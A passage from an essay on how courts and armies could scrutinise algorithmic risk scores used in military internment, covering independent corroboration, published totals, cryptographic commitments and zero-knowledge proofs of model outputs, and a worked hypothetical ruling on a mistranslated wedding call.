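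The rule depends on what counts as independent, because two files that each contain a score and a human source can differ in how strongly they point to guilt. Suppose one in ten flagged men is guilty, and an informant is three times as likely to accuse a guilty man as an innocent one. If the informant comes forward without knowing about the flag, the chance that the man is guilty rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If an officer instead asks about the man by name because of the flag, and the informant, wanting to please, is only 1.2 times as likely to accuse a guilty man as an innocent one, the chance rises to about 12 per cent.

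Decision-makers may not notice whether corroboration is independent of the program. Hughes and colleagues found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when interpretable, non-AI sources corroborated it. That extra trust is sensible if the sources are separate, but misplaced if the program's flag prompted the human report. A corroboration rule therefore needs a provenance record with dates, so that the judge can tell whether the flag or the report came first.

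Even proper corroboration may not be enough, as the 25 per cent shows, so the judge still has to apply the legal standard for internment to all the evidence. The rule works without any explanation of the model, and an army could adopt it immediately. Its drawback is that the army may have to release a dangerous man whom only the software had noticed. The army could still watch him, and if he is as dangerous as the score suggests, this has a reasonable chance of producing evidence that a judge can use.

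### Publishing policies and totals

Deeks returned to the problem of opaque software inside secret operations in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. She argues that national security AI will make it harder for Congress, courts and the government's own lawyers to check what agencies do, because they already struggle to see classified decisions and the officials who made those decisions may be unable to explain the software behind them. She wants agencies to uphold what she calls public law values, which include acting lawfully and effectively and being able to justify a decision. Much of the checking would have to happen inside government, under rules that Congress and the executive set in advance.

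Even if the files stay secret, an army could publish which decisions its software may influence, how many people it interned in cases that involved an algorithmic conclusion, and how many of them reviewers later released. If reviewers released detainees the software had flagged twice as often as others, a judge would have some reason to be wary of its flags. The totals would not show whether a particular flag was right, and a high release rate can have other causes, such as overcrowded prisons.

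The 2024 framework made a small start by requiring agencies to publish each year how many exemptions from its safeguards they had granted. A count reveals little about what each exemption allowed, and the framework lasted less than twenty months. The American privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that the replacement gives agencies little guidance on protecting civil liberties. This criticism is broadly right about the memorandum itself, which left the details to later policies and a classified annex.

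### Proving which model produced the score

The measures so far depend on trusting the agency or somebody with clearance. Cryptography could let the detainee's own lawyer check one part of the case without seeing any secrets. It begins with a commitment, a kind of digital sealed envelope. Before using a model, the agency calculates

$$c=H(M,r)$$

Here *M* is the complete model file and *r* is a long random number. *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second model that produces the same string. The agency publishes *c* and keeps *M* and *r* secret. Without *r*, outsiders could guess a model as simple as a points table, hash their guess and check whether the result matched *c*. The agency commits to the detainee's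 record in the same way.

The agency then makes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the wedding case, the statement would be that the model and the record in the two envelopes together give 0.87. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of small equations, one for each addition or multiplication.
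2. The agency fills in all the intermediate results and commits to them too.
3. The software combines the equations into two polynomials (formulas built from powers of a variable). They are identical if every equation holds, and different if even one fails.
4. The lawyer's computer compares the polynomials at one random point. The agency has mixed in random numbers, so the values at that point give away nothing about the model.

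Checking one point is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false calculation has at most about one chance in 10⁷⁰ of passing. In practice, the software derives the point from the commitments, so the agency can't choose a convenient one and the two sides don't need to exchange messages.

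*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes these tools for secret surveillance rules. An agency would post commitments to its secret records and rules on a public ledger, then prove that the records complied with the rules. It could not backdate a record or alter one without detection. The paper does not cover risk scores, but the proposal is easy to extend to them because a classified model is also a secret rule that an agency applies to secret records.

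An organisation with something to hide could supply a false explanation of a model's decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a proof that the committed model produced the decision and that the organisation correctly carried out an explanation method called LIME. LIME tries a model on many slight variations of a person's record and fits a simple formula to the results. For small neural networks, making a proof took at most about a minute and a half, checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes.

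Language models are far larger, but *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported generating proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That would easily be fast enough for an internment review.

Neither kind of proof shows that the input was true. The agency could prove that its model returned 0.87 for the wedding record, even though that record names the wrong speaker. It could also prove the output of a badly designed model. If the army had committed to the recording on the day of the call, a later proof could tie the record to that recording, but it could not establish whose voice it was. Proving an explanation also does not fix the weaknesses of the method that produced it.

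The proof adds little for a judge with clearance, because a cleared expert can run the model again. It would be more useful to the detainee's lawyer or an ally's court. The commitment alone seems the better trade-off for most armies, because lodging a string of characters with the court takes seconds and an expert could later confirm that nobody had changed the model or its threshold to fit the case. No army is publicly known to do this for detention decisions.

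### The wedding file, with the measures applied

Suppose the army adds everything it can to the wedding file. The provenance record shows that the call was an input to the score. It also shows that an informant said the man "moves things for them" only after an officer, prompted by the flag, had asked about him by name. A label shows that software transcribed and translated the call and that a language model drafted the summary.

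According to the validation report, the program flags 60 per cent of real facilitators in the province and 6 per cent of other men at its threshold of 0.80. The army estimates that one man in a hundred is a facilitator. Among 10,000 men, the program would flag 60 of the 100 facilitators and 594 of the other 9,900, so about one flag in eleven would be right. A 9 per cent chance is "very unlikely" on the scale in Directive 203, and far lower than a reader might infer from 0.87.

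The court's expert confirms from the commitment that the model has not changed, then runs it without the call. The score falls to 0.58. The army also gives the man a gist: somebody used his phone on a stated date to arrange a van for Thursday. He names the bride and sends for his brother. The judge could then write:

> The army alleges that the internee arranges transport for an armed group. It relies on a telephone call, a risk score and an informant. The call is part of the score, so I count it once. I give the informant's answer little weight because an officer suggested the internee's name to him and he gave no date, place or cargo. On the army's own figures, about one in eleven of the program's flags is right, and it would not have flagged the internee without the call. The internee's brother says that he, not the internee, made the call, to order chairs for a wedding. An interpreter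 has replayed the recording and confirms that the word translated as "equipment" can mean chairs. I accept the brother's account. I cannot say why the program gave the internee's other calls and movements the weight it did. They do not show what he was doing, and they do not amount to imperative reasons of security. I order his release.

The judge could put the sentences about the informant and the program's threshold in a closed version of the ruling. The army and a higher court could still check the reasons, and the next judge would know to ask whether a call had been counted twice.

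If the army had refused to give the gist, the judge would not have learned about the brother, but could still have found that the flag was weak and that the informant's answer was not independent. The measures could also support detention. If the informant had described a delivery of detonators before the program flagged anyone, and soldiers had found them where he said, the judge could uphold the order on that evidence with little need for the score.

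### What the agencies fear

The agencies' best argument against disclosure is that it shows an enemy what the agencies watch. Suppose the army told the man flagged by the two-fact rule what he scored, and what he would have scored without the watched contact or without the visit to the meeting site. He would then know three of the rule's four possible scores, and could advise others to leave their phones at home before a meeting. An enemy who understood the rule could also lay a false trail, for instance by having someone carry a rival's phone to the site.

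This is a good reason to keep weights and thresholds from the detainee, but a poor one for keeping them from a judge or cleared expert. The detainee mostly needs facts about himself, which he can answer without knowing how much each one counted. Disclosing some facts, such as the wedding call, would expose a source. If no safe gist exists, the army has to decide whether detaining him is worth exposing the source, as American prosecutors must when a judge rejects their substitute for classified evidence.

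Error rates can help an enemy too. A group that learns that a program misses 40 per cent of facilitators may take more risks. The judge needs that figure to decide how much weight to give a flag, but the public version could leave it out and give only the false positive rate.

Agencies also object to the work involved. The 2026 memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI. But it requires testing, so much of the material for a validation report should already exist. Software can also log its inputs as it runs. Expert time is harder to find. An army that captures 5,000 people in a month cannot have an expert examine every file before the first review.

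The army could have an expert examine a random 100 of the 5,000 files. If one file in ten counted the same evidence twice, the sample would contain about ten such files, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in 30,000. The army would then know to search the other 4,900 files for the same mistake, and software could help if it had kept the provenance records.
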